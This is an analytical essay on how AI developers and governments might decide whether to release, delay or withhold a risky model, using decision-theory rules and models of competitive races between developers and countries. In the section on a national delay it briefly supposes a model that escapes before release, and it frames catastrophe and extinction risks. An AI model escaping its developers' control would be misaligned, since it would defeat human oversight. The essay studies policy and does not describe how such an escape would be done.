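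Whoever sets the standard can adjust it to suit the answer they want. A company eager to launch could demand strict proof that its own system is dangerous and accept a rumour about a rival. Campaigners for a ban could do the reverse. The same standard should therefore apply to the dangers of release and of restraint, and someone other than the developer should set it before the dispute begins. A public regulator is the obvious candidate, though regulators have biases too, such as the fear of blame, and can dismiss risks too readily. Phillips-Robins notes that the US Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero, and proposes instructing agencies not to dismiss a risk merely because it falls below an arbitrary threshold.

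### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

A developer can be cautious without considering only the worst case. Buchak argues that a reasonable person may give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities, while still giving some weight to better ones. One version of this approach weights the best outcome by the square of its probability. If the probability of danger is 5%, the safe outcome gets a weight of 0.95², or about 0.90, and the dangerous one gets the remaining 0.10, nearly double its probability. With these weights, release is worth −7 and delay is worth 67. Delay becomes better than release at a 1.0% probability of danger, compared with 2.1% when outcomes are weighted by probability alone, and withholding becomes better than delay at 38%, compared with 61.5%.

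Adding the rival scenario at 0.1% lowers the value of delay only to 65 and leaves release at −7. Buchak's method therefore keeps much of the caution that makes maximin appealing but is far less sensitive to remote possibilities. It needs probabilities, so a developer that has none cannot use it.

Buchak also gives a moral reason for this caution. When a decision affects people whose attitudes to risk are unknown, the decision-maker should assume that those people are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She applies this to climate policy and future people, but it also fits an AI release that exposes outsiders to risk without asking them. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) likewise argues that risk aversion is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than ignorance of the probabilities. If so, a developer with a precise estimate of the danger would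 still have a reason to be careful.

### Setting caution by the cost of each error

In testing, holding back a safe system is a false alarm and releasing a dangerous one is a miss. Persson (2016), in *What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?*, considers extra precaution justified when misses are worse than false alarms. Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, a method for deciding whether a noisy measurement shows something real, to calculate how much extra precaution is justified.

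The strength of a test result is its likelihood ratio, the probability of getting that result from a dangerous system divided by the probability of getting it from a safe one. If a test flags 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, an alarm has a ratio of 9, and a pass has a ratio of 10/90, or 0.11. The developer should hold back its system when the ratio is higher than a critical value:

(probability of safety / probability of danger) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss),

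where the probabilities are those from before the test. For a choice between delay and release, these costs are 20 and 950, so at a 5% probability of danger the critical ratio is 19 × 20/950 = 0.4. The developer should therefore delay even if the evidence points towards safety, unless it does so by more than 2.5 to 1.

Kaivanto distinguishes red, amber and green zones. A simplified version, with two of the tests from earlier examples, looks like this:

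| Probability of danger before the test | Share of dangerous and safe systems flagged | Critical ratio | Ratio after a pass | Ratio after an alarm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% and 45% | 0.4 | 0.73 | 1.33 | Red: delay either way |
| 5% | 90% and 10% | 0.4 | 0.11 | 9 | Amber: the result decides |
| 0.1% | 90% and 10% | 21 | 0.11 | 9 | Green: release either way |

In the red zone, the test is too weak to outweigh the difference between the two costs, so the developer should not wait for proof of danger before acting. Kaivanto thinks the weak precautionary principle is right about this. The green zone similarly supports a weak "innovation principle", which requires regulators to count the benefits lost by blocking a technology. In the amber zone, Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring. Regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product on a limited scale under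 supervision, can keep a decision in this zone by limiting the possible damage while evidence accumulates.

If nobody trusts the tests, every result has a ratio of 1, and the decision depends only on whether the critical ratio is above or below 1. People who disagree about the costs may then split between demanding a ban and demanding no restrictions. Kaivanto expects such polarisation over AI wherever the public loses trust in science.

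The critical ratio also depends on the precaution. In a choice between withholding and release, a false alarm results in a loss of 100 and a miss in a loss of 1,000, so the ratio is 1.9 instead of 0.4. Evidence that justifies a delay may therefore be much too weak to justify a ban. The calculation also includes any danger the precaution creates. A 0.1% chance that a delay leads to an extra loss of 1,200 adds 1.2 to the loss from a false alarm and subtracts 1.2 from the loss from a miss. This raises the critical ratio only from 0.40 to 0.42, whereas a similar possibility was enough to reverse the choice under maximin.

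All this requires the losses from errors to be finite. If a miss were infinitely bad, the critical ratio would be zero, and no evidence could justify release. Kaivanto thinks the strong precautionary principles imply values of this kind, and sees the reverse position in the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, which argues that speculative concerns should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI.

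Kaivanto admits that opposing interest groups would dispute every number in the formula. He also doubts that the method can work for general-purpose AI models, because nobody can list all their uses or the consequences of each error. The method is easier to apply to one function of a model, such as reading medical scans, where a regulator can estimate how many patients a delay would leave untreated and how many a faulty system would misdiagnose.

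## Regret and other rules for unknown probabilities

A developer that distrusts every estimate of the danger can still take account of what too much caution would lose. The regret of an option in a scenario is the gap between what it yields and what the best option for that scenario would have yielded. Minimax regret is the rule that picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the release table, the best payoff is 100 if the system is safe (from release) and 0 if it is dangerous (from withholding), so the regrets are:

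| Option | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Delay | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Withhold | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Minimax regret therefore picks delay. Maximin picks withholding because it compares only the worst outcomes, so the 100 lost by withholding a safe system does not affect the result.

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret in 1951, in a review of a book by Abraham Wald, who had studied maximin. According to Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" and complained that it can lead people to ignore any amount of evidence. In a medical trial with equal groups, minimax regret comes close to choosing the treatment with the better average result, while maximin disregards the results. Manski adds that "regret" is only shorthand for how far a choice falls short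 of the best one, so the rule does not depend on anyone's feelings. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which agree only in special cases. They agree, for example, when the best achievable payoff is the same in every scenario.

Minimax regret also avoids a weakness of maximin described earlier. If the developer measures every payoff relative to a release on schedule, maximin switches to release, but the regrets stay the same because all the payoffs in each scenario change by the same amount. Anderson and Zachary (2022) describe a related advantage in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*. Suppose another company's system might cause a loss of 4,999 if the developer releases and 5,000 if it does anything else. Maximin then picks release to save one unit, but minimax regret still picks delay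 because the largest regret in the new scenario is 1. However, an unlikely scenario can still determine the choice under minimax regret if the options differ greatly in it. In the earlier case where a rival fills the gap, delay has a regret of 1,250, so minimax regret also picks release, however unlikely the scenario is.

### Climate policy

Economists have applied minimax regret to climate change, where experts disagree about the probabilities and about how much future losses should count. Clarke (2015), in *Climate policy decisions under uncertainty*, considers a policy that costs C and might prevent a loss of L. The policy may work, it may turn out to be unnecessary, or it may fail, leaving society with both C and L. Failure is the worst outcome, so a government following maximin would never act if failure were possible. The largest regret from acting is C, the wasted cost, and the largest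 regret from not acting is L − C. A government following minimax regret would therefore adopt the policy if L is more than twice C. Comparing expected values gives the same threshold if the policy has a 50% chance of being both necessary and effective.

In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) tried the rule on a larger problem. They combined six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7% a year, and worked out the best path of emission cuts for each of the 42 combinations. They then calculated how much each path, and doing nothing, would lose if a different combination were correct. Under all nine sets of cost and damage assumptions they tried, the minimax-regret choice was a path designed for a 2% discount rate. In seven of the nine, warming stayed below 2°C.

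The rule favors the low discount rate because the possible errors differ so much in size. In one calculation, doing nothing costs 42% of the present value of future world output if the right rate is 1%, compared with 3.5% under the best policy. If the right rate is 5%, the figures are 0.79% and 0.51%. The rule still calls for less spending than the policies designed for 1%, presumably because those would spend too much if a higher rate were right.

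DeCanio and colleagues use the range of rates partly to represent moral disagreement, and they see minimax regret as a way to build consensus. People with different values can each judge how far a policy falls short by their own standards, and the rule picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. This is attractive for AI because people disagree about how much future generations count. But comparing the shortfalls requires a common scale. If 20 billion is at stake under one moral view and 1,000 under another, the first view will nearly always determine the choice, much as it does under fanaticism.

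### An option that nobody picks

Suppose the developer could also publish the model's weights, the numbers that define it, so that anyone could run and modify it. Publication would be worth 1,200 if the system is safe, because many more people would benefit, and −2,000 if it is dangerous. The best payoff for a safe system rises from 100 to 1,200, which changes every regret in that column:

| Option | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
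|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Delay | 1,120 | 50 | 1,120 |
| Withhold | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Publish | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Under minimax regret, the developer now chooses release instead of delay. Publication has the largest regret, so the developer does not choose it, but adding it as an option reverses the choice between release and delay, whose payoffs have not changed. If a government then banned publication, the developer would go back to delaying, even though it had never intended to publish.

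The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. Most theories of rational choice include the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option nobody chooses should not alter the choice among the rest. Anderson and Zachary prove that minimax regret's violation of this principle is widespread. If an option is the single best one in at least one scenario, someone can add another option that makes it the minimax-regret choice. Withholding is best when the system is dangerous, so an opponent of release could propose an emergency programme worth −1,000 if the system is safe and 1,000 if it is dangerous. The largest regrets would then be 2,000 for release, 1,050 for delay, 1,000 for withholding and 1,100 for the programme, so the rule would select withholding.

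This matters most when the people who propose options have an interest in the result. Anderson and Zachary consider firms that submit projects to a public planner, but the same applies to a company or campaign group advising an AI regulator. They suggest measuring regret from the median payoff in each scenario instead of the best one, because a single extreme option barely moves the median. In the release table, this version of the rule picks delay whether or not publication is one of the options.

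The rule can also give different answers depending on whether a developer makes its decisions separately or together. In an adaptation of another of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a developer has two systems that are either both safe or both dangerous. Delaying a system loses 3 if it is safe, and releasing it loses 4 if it is dangerous. If the developer decides on each system separately, it should delay both, since 3 is less than 4. If it decides on them together, the largest regret is 6 for delaying both, 8 for releasing both, and 4 for delaying one and releasing the other. It should therefore delay only one, even though neither system affects the other.

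### What defenders reply

The defenders' first reply is that minimax regret ignores options that are merely distractions. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) adopts a weaker principle from the economist Jörg Stoye about options that are not strictly best in any scenario. Adding such an option changes a minimax-regret choice only if the new option is itself chosen. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this rules out the decoy effect, in which shoppers switch between two products because the shop has added a third that is plainly worse than one of them. Publication is not a decoy, because if the system is safe, publishing is by far the best option and a developer that does not publish gives up a great deal.

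Manski replies that consistency has no value for its own sake, and that critics should show how breaking the principle makes anyone worse off. He observes that when minimax regret picks a single option, no other option is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one. The economist Amartya Sen likewise argued that the context of a choice matters more than whether it satisfies an axiom.

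These replies explain why the regrets rise when publication becomes possible, but they do not justify the switch. Release is still only 20 better than delay if the system is safe and 950 worse if it is dangerous. Manski's guarantee also does not exclude every poor choice. Suppose release yields 100 if the system is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, delay yields 40 or −55, and withholding always yields 0. Delay has the lowest maximum regret, 60 compared with 100 for each of the others, yet at every probability of danger either release or withholding has a higher expected value. Tossing a coin to choose between those two would yield more on average than delay, whether the system is safe or dangerous.

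There is no simple way to keep regret while removing its dependence on irrelevant alternatives. Anderson and Zachary prove that, under mild conditions, any regret-based rule that respects the independence of irrelevant alternatives amounts to comparing expected values calculated from some set of probabilities. Anyone who uses minimax regret should therefore settle the list of options before working out the payoffs, and leave out any option that the law forbids or the developer would refuse anyway.

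### Weighting the best and worst cases

Another compromise, proposed by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, is to score each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, with weight α on the worst. The Hurwicz rule is the same as maximin when α is 1, and picks the option with the best possible outcome when α is 0. In the release table, no option does better when the system is dangerous than when it is safe, so the scores are the expected values given earlier with α in place of p, and the thresholds are again 2.1% and 61.5%. However, α expresses pessimism, while p expresses belief about the system. The two rules can also recommend different options when there are more than two scenarios. For example, an option that yields 100 in nine scenarios and −100 in one has the same Hurwicz score as an option that yields −100 in nine and 100 in one.

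Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, applies the weights to whole models of a risk instead of single outcomes, and calls this the α-precautionary principle. Suppose one model predicts an expected harm of $1 billion from a decision and another predicts $10 billion, and nobody can say which is more likely to be right. An official who gives the more pessimistic model a weight of 70% would treat the expected harm as $7.3 billion. Farber also allows for risk aversion within each model. Farber, a law professor, thinks the principle suggests strong precautions against climate change and weaker ones for nanotechnology. The principle also counts the benefits lost through excessive caution, so it is less restrictive when the best case is extremely good.

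Under Farber's method, officials decide what the best and worst plausible cases are and how pessimistic to be. He argues that politicians and the public can understand these questions, whereas a technical risk analysis often hides similar value judgements. For advanced AI, people disagree sharply about all three answers. Because the best case is enormous gains and the worst is extinction, a small change in α or in what counts as plausible could turn a recommendation to release into one to withhold.

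### A range of probabilities

Experts who cannot agree on one probability may still agree on a range. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an experiment with two urns, one containing 50 red and 50 black balls and the other containing 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whether they are betting on red or on black. No single probability can explain both preferences, because red and black in the second urn cannot both have a chance below one half. Economists call this dislike of unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion, and Farber reports strong evidence that people have it.

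In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a rule for such preferences, usually called maximin expected utility. The decision-maker starts with a set of probabilities, finds the lowest expected value of each option across that set, and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. The rule is the same as maximising expected value if the set contains only one probability, and the same as maximin if it contains every possible probability.

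Suppose the developer believes only that the probability of danger lies between 1% and 10%. The expected values are then:

| | Release | Delay | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger 1% | 89 | 78.7 | 0 |
| Danger 10% | −10 | 67 | 0 |
| Equal weight on both | 39.5 | 72.9 | 0 |

The lowest expected values are −10, 67 and 0, so maximin expected utility picks delay. The α-precautionary principle also picks delay unless the weight on the higher probability is below about 12%. Remote scenarios have limited influence if the developer can put an upper limit on their probability. For example, giving the rival scenario a probability of up to 0.1% lowers the lowest expected value of delay only from 67 to 65.7.

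*Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that maximin expected utility, unlike minimax regret, never reverses the order of two options because a third becomes available. If the developer could publish the weights, the rule would rank publication first, since its lowest expected value is 880 with the invented payoffs. Delay would still rank above release, whether or not publication was banned.

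The rule can go wrong when someone considers decisions one at a time. Suppose a person thinks the chance of drawing red from Ellsberg's second urn is between 40% and 60%. A ticket that pays 100 if the ball is red has a lowest expected value of 40, as does one that pays 100 if the ball is black. The person would refuse either ticket at a price of 45, although buying both would guarantee a profit of 10. A laboratory that assessed two projects separately could likewise reject both, even if their risks offset each other.

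Maximin expected utility also gives the most pessimistic probability full influence, even if hardly anyone believes it. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) gives less credible probabilities less weight, and applies this to regret instead of value. A better-known alternative is the smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected value v under every probability in the set, and chooses the option with the highest average of a function φ(v), weighting each probability by how credible they judge it to be. The slope of φ falls as v rises, which gives low values extra importance.

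Suppose a developer gives 90% credence to a 1% chance of danger and 10% credence to a 10% chance. The overall probability of danger is 1.9%, so release has the higher expected value, 79.1 compared with 77.5 for delay. Now let φ(v) = −e^(−v/50), which represents a fairly strong dislike of ambiguity. When the average of φ for each option is converted back into the table's units, release is equivalent to a guaranteed payoff of about 65 and delay to one of about 77, so the developer should delay. Ambiguity aversion lowers the value of release much more because its expected value differs by 99 between the two chances of danger, while that of delay differs by less than 12.

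People still disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is reasonable. Critics hold that a developer with a best estimate of 1.9% should act on that figure, since disliking an unknown risk does not make it larger. They can add that the developer should fund more research if it would narrow the range. A defender can reply that the 90% and 10% are little more than guesses, and that someone deciding for the public should avoid options that do badly if the guesses are wrong.

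### Plans that do tolerably well

Robust decision-making is a method for choosing a plan without first agreeing on probabilities. It was developed largely at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Analysts run a model under many combinations of assumptions and look for a plan that does tolerably well in most of them. They then identify which assumptions make the plan fail and try to improve it. People who disagree about the assumptions may still agree on a plan.

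A small version is possible with the release table. Let the probability of danger be 1%, 5%, 10% or 30%. Let delay yield either 80 or 40 if the system is safe, and either −50 or −600 if it is dangerous, which reflects the earlier disagreement about how much waiting loses and achieves. This makes 16 cases. Suppose that an option does tolerably well if its expected value is within 30 of the best option's. The number of cases in which each option passes is:

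| Probability of danger | Release | Delay | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 5% | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 10% | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 30% | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Total | 10 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

Release and delay have almost equal totals, but their failures are more informative. Delay fails in three cases where the danger is 5% or less and waiting loses a lot, and in two where the danger is 30% and the repairs do little. The developer could avoid the first kind of failure by limiting the delay or giving some customers access in the meantime, and the second by planning to withhold the system unless the repairs have worked. Release fails by at least 230 whenever the danger is 30%, and adjusting the delay would not help with that.

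The choice between release and delay should not depend on how many cases each option passes. Adding four cases with a 0.5% probability of danger would mean that release passes 14 of 20 cases and delay passes 13, although nobody had learned anything about the system. Counting treats every case as equally important, which has much the same effect as giving the cases equal probabilities.

### Insurers and catastrophe stories

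All these methods need a list of scenarios, and for AI the list is uncertain. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI therefore presents a harder problem than Knightian uncertainty, in which the possible outcomes are at least known. Doctors may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and what it costs to treat. Nobody knows as much about an attack with a biological weapon that an AI system helped to design. People also tend to infer future dangers only from past ones, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem.

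Their model is an American programme for terrorism insurance. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, where no such attack had happened. The request specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, so that each company could work out its claims for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

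Carpenter and colleagues propose to do the same for AI, repeatedly and on a larger scale. One group would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and losses of each, and decision-makers would summarise the results. Each round would move some events from those nobody has imagined to those people have imagined but not yet seen. In the simplest mathematical version, catastrophes occur at random at a constant average rate and each causes a random loss, so the expected annual loss is the rate multiplied by the average loss.

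Suppose the underwriters estimate a 1% annual chance of an accident that costs $5 billion and a 0.01% annual chance of one that costs $1 trillion. The expected losses are $50 million and $100 million a year. A one-year delay that prevented both would be worth up to $150 million, but it would seem to be worth only $50 million if nobody had thought of the second accident.

The proposal could also reduce exaggerated fears, because a vague threat may look less likely once someone has to explain each step. But it could inflate fears too, because a detailed story often seems more believable even though every added detail makes it less probable. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently, which should help keep enthusiasm for a story from influencing its estimated probability. However, underwriters normally learn from claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe.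 They have least reason to be accurate about extinction, since nobody would be left to claim. Their estimates are probably most useful for large but survivable accidents, and should have wide ranges even there.

### Probabilities hidden in a range

Anyone who declines to state a probability may still commit to one by choosing scenarios or a range. In its 2015 report, Britain's electricity system operator considered 19 scenarios to decide how much generating capacity the country would need for the winter of 2019–20. Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme scenarios determined the minimax-regret answer of 47.8 gigawatts. The other 17 could have changed considerably without affecting it. They prove that two scenarios generally determine the result when planners choose a single quantity. The length of a delay is also a single quantity. Anderson and Zachary conclude that the problem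 of choosing probabilities largely becomes one of choosing extreme scenarios.

Sometimes one can calculate the hidden probability. Suppose the developer can delay the system for some customers and withhold it from the rest, and that benefits and damage are proportional to the number of customers. The largest possible regret is lowest, at 38.5, when about 77% of customers get the system after the delay. Maximizing expected value would allow this mixture only if the probability of danger were 61.5%, because delay and withholding would then be equally good, but the developer never said it thought danger was that likely. If better repairs reduced the loss from delaying a dangerous system from 50 to 40, the hidden probability would rise to 66.7%, although the repairs are no evidence that the system is dangerous. A defender of the rule can conclude that the figure is not a belief, while a critic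 can conclude that the rule responds to the wrong things.

Ranges have a similar effect. In the release table, a developer that applies maximin expected utility to a range of 1% to 10% acts as if the probability of danger were 10%. If someone persuaded it to extend the range to 70%, the lowest expected value of delay would be −11, and it would withhold the system. Clarke admits that his method also depends partly on probabilities, because deciding which scenarios are plausible enough to include implies some threshold.

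Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, warn that a list of scenarios can be too short or too long. A list that is too short assumes knowledge that nobody has. For example, if a developer considered only the possibility that its system was safe, release would seem better than every alternative and no rule would recommend a delay. Adding too many scenarios, however, ignores what people do know. Dominitz and Manski want the list to be realistic, but concede that it is hard to say what "realistic" means. For research, they favour starting with weak assumptions and strengthening them step by step to see what each one adds.

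In the release table, delay is best at every probability between the two thresholds, so a developer whose range lies between them needs no further assumptions. A range of 1% to 10% extends below the lower threshold, so the evidence alone does not settle the choice. A developer that delays in that case should say whether it doubts the lower figures or wants to guard against the higher ones.

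## When rivals respond to a delay

The calculations so far treat a rival as a scenario with a probability and a payoff, but rivals watch what a developer does and choose how to respond. The effect of a delay therefore depends on who else delays. One company can wait alone, one country can slow all its companies, or all the leading developers can slow down together.

A delay achieves less if developers outside it catch up, if work moves to them, or if chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime. But if other developers copy the restraint, a short delay can achieve much more than expected for its length.

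### One company waits

Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Suppose a company is three months ahead and postpones a dangerous model by six months. If a rival releases a similar model after three months, the company has postponed the danger by only three months. The rest of the delay affects only whose model comes first. With leads this short, Anthropic's postponement of at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial", could use up much of a lead.

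While a company waits, its customers and staff can move to a rival. But the company still has its computers and can use them for safety research or for a larger training run afterwards. Bostrom adds that if the case for more precautions is very clear, a competitor that catches up may agree to stop too, perhaps with encouragement from the government.

Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on rivals imitating Anthropic's safety practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of these practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in adopting them. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Recently, OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company after Anthropic made the same promise. This is some evidence of imitation, but admitting evaluators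 is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

### A race in which each team chooses its own safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

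Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, a loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when

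s = μ/(en),

or s is 1 if this comes to more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher μ means more, because cutting corners matters less when capability differs widely between teams.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

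| Teams and enmity | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about teams' capabilities raises the risk because a team that learns it is weak has to gamble to win. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it can be careful only in proportion to its lead. Its safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the next team.

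There are exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Public information can also be safer than private information when μ and e are both low. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.2, the risk is 35% if all capabilities are public and 72% if each team knows only its own.

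The teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety once and never see what the others do. Real companies can respond to each other over years, and secrecy may then do harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to keep to a slower pace, plausibly because neither can tell whether the other is still holding back. The 2013 model therefore does not show that companies should hide their progress from each other.

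### How much one careful team can change

The same model shows how much restraint depends on the response. Take five teams that know nobody's capability, with μ = 2 and e = 1. Each chooses a safety of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. Now suppose that some of them publicly commit to full safety, s = 1. Working through the assumptions of Armstrong and colleagues gives these risks:

| Teams committed to full safety | Others keep their safety at 0.4 | Others choose their best response |
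|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| One of five | 58% | 50% |
| Four of five | 30% | 10% |
| All five | 0% | 0% |

One careful team lowers the risk by only two percentage points if the others carry on as before, because it now wins 3% of the time. But its restraint also improves the other teams' chances of winning. They then have more to lose from causing a disaster, so their best response is to raise their safety to about 0.48. If four teams are careful and the fifth doesn't respond, the fifth wins half the time, and half the original risk remains.

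*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about commitments. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, competitors should respond to a convincing promise of caution by slowing down too, which can leave every firm better off.

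The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for them, but they race anyway. In an example with invented numbers, four firms will race whatever a fifth does, and they create a 9% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm would lose 1,000. If the fifth firm stays out, its expected value is −90. If it enters, the chance of catastrophe rises to 10%, but without a catastrophe the firm has a one in five chance of a prize of 100. Its expected value is then 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −82, so it enters, although all five would be better off if nobody raced.

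The fifth firm would stay out if its entry added more than about 1.8 percentage points of risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the stronger claim that even the risk of an enormous catastrophe does not deter racing, because the loss appears in every competitor's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. That follows if no single firm's actions change the risk, but this assumption is doubtful for a handful of leading developers, each of which may add a substantial share of the risk.

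In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more computing power or money always brings AGI sooner. When only a few firms are racing, the extra resources can also make the outcome safer, because firms have enough to spend on both speed and safety. A government that limits computing power could therefore do harm in that case. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A cautious public project could also help by encouraging private firms to be more careful.

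### One mistaken developer is enough

A dangerous release can also result from an honest mistake. Suppose five developers have built similar dangerous systems, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its system safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake and releases its system is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With 20 developers, it is 88%. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse, and it arises because anyone can act alone, so the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic.

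Restraint, by contrast, works only if nearly everyone joins. If each of the five independently has a 90% chance of joining a pause, the chance that all of them join is 59%.

The 41% chance of a release applies only if the five developers make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same tests and overlook the same faults, the chance is closer to 10%. A developer can also learn from the others' restraint. Suppose the initial chance that the system is dangerous is 5%, and each developer's assessment is wrong 10% of the time in either direction. A developer that judges the system safe would estimate a 0.6% chance of danger from its own assessment alone. If it knows that the other four examined the system and judged it dangerous, it should raise that estimate to 97%. The others' restraint is much weaker evidence if they held back for commercial reasons.

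Requiring a majority of the five to approve would cut the chance of releasing a dangerous system from 41% to 0.9%. Giving each of them a veto would cut it to one in 100,000, but would also make it easier to block a safe system. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them blocks it.

### One country slows down

A government can stop its own companies from overtaking each other, so a national delay can last longer than a company's. If the country wants to stay ahead of others, the delay can last only as long as its lead. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months, and at 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American ones closely.

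ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. The companies train on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, and reuse methods that American companies have already shown to work. Suppose American companies keep building models at the same pace but release each one six months later. If following is worth six months of progress, the delay sets Chinese companies back about as much as it helps them catch up, and the gap between the best available models hardly changes. The delay would then protect the American lead without slowing the growth of capabilities inside American companies, so it would do little about a model that escapes before release.

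Limiting the computing power for training would slow that growth but use up some of the lead. ChinaTalk expects the loss to be smaller than it sounds, because each step in capability requires several times the computing power of the one before. If each step took three times as much, for example, a company that gave up half its computing power would fall behind by about 0.6 of a step.

If all American development stopped when China was six and a half months behind, Chinese companies would catch up in six and a half months at their present speed, or in 13 months if they advanced half as fast without new American models to follow. The halved speed is made up for illustration, and it could be too low because spies can steal unreleased methods and models.

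Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the American advantage lies mainly in having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. The United States can therefore run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, so it could slow down without losing its lead. He considers three objections: China might pool its computing power when American companies cannot, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. Pooling could matter a great deal, because if five American companies split their country's computing power equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project that used all of China's.

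The usual argument against a national delay is that countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both prefer slowing down together to racing together, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this argument on the grounds that it overestimates the rewards of winning and that racing makes the other side more likely to race. If a country would rather slow down jointly than win, for example because the winner might lose control of its AI, racing is no longer its best choice in every case. It should slow down if it trusts the other side to do so, and the problem is then how to establish that trust.

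### All the leading developers slow down

No close rival can catch up if all the leading developers slow down. Longer delays require more developers to join. A six-month delay only has to include those less than six months behind, while a five-year delay has to include nearly everyone who could build a similar system in that time. Longer agreements are therefore harder to reach and easier to undermine.

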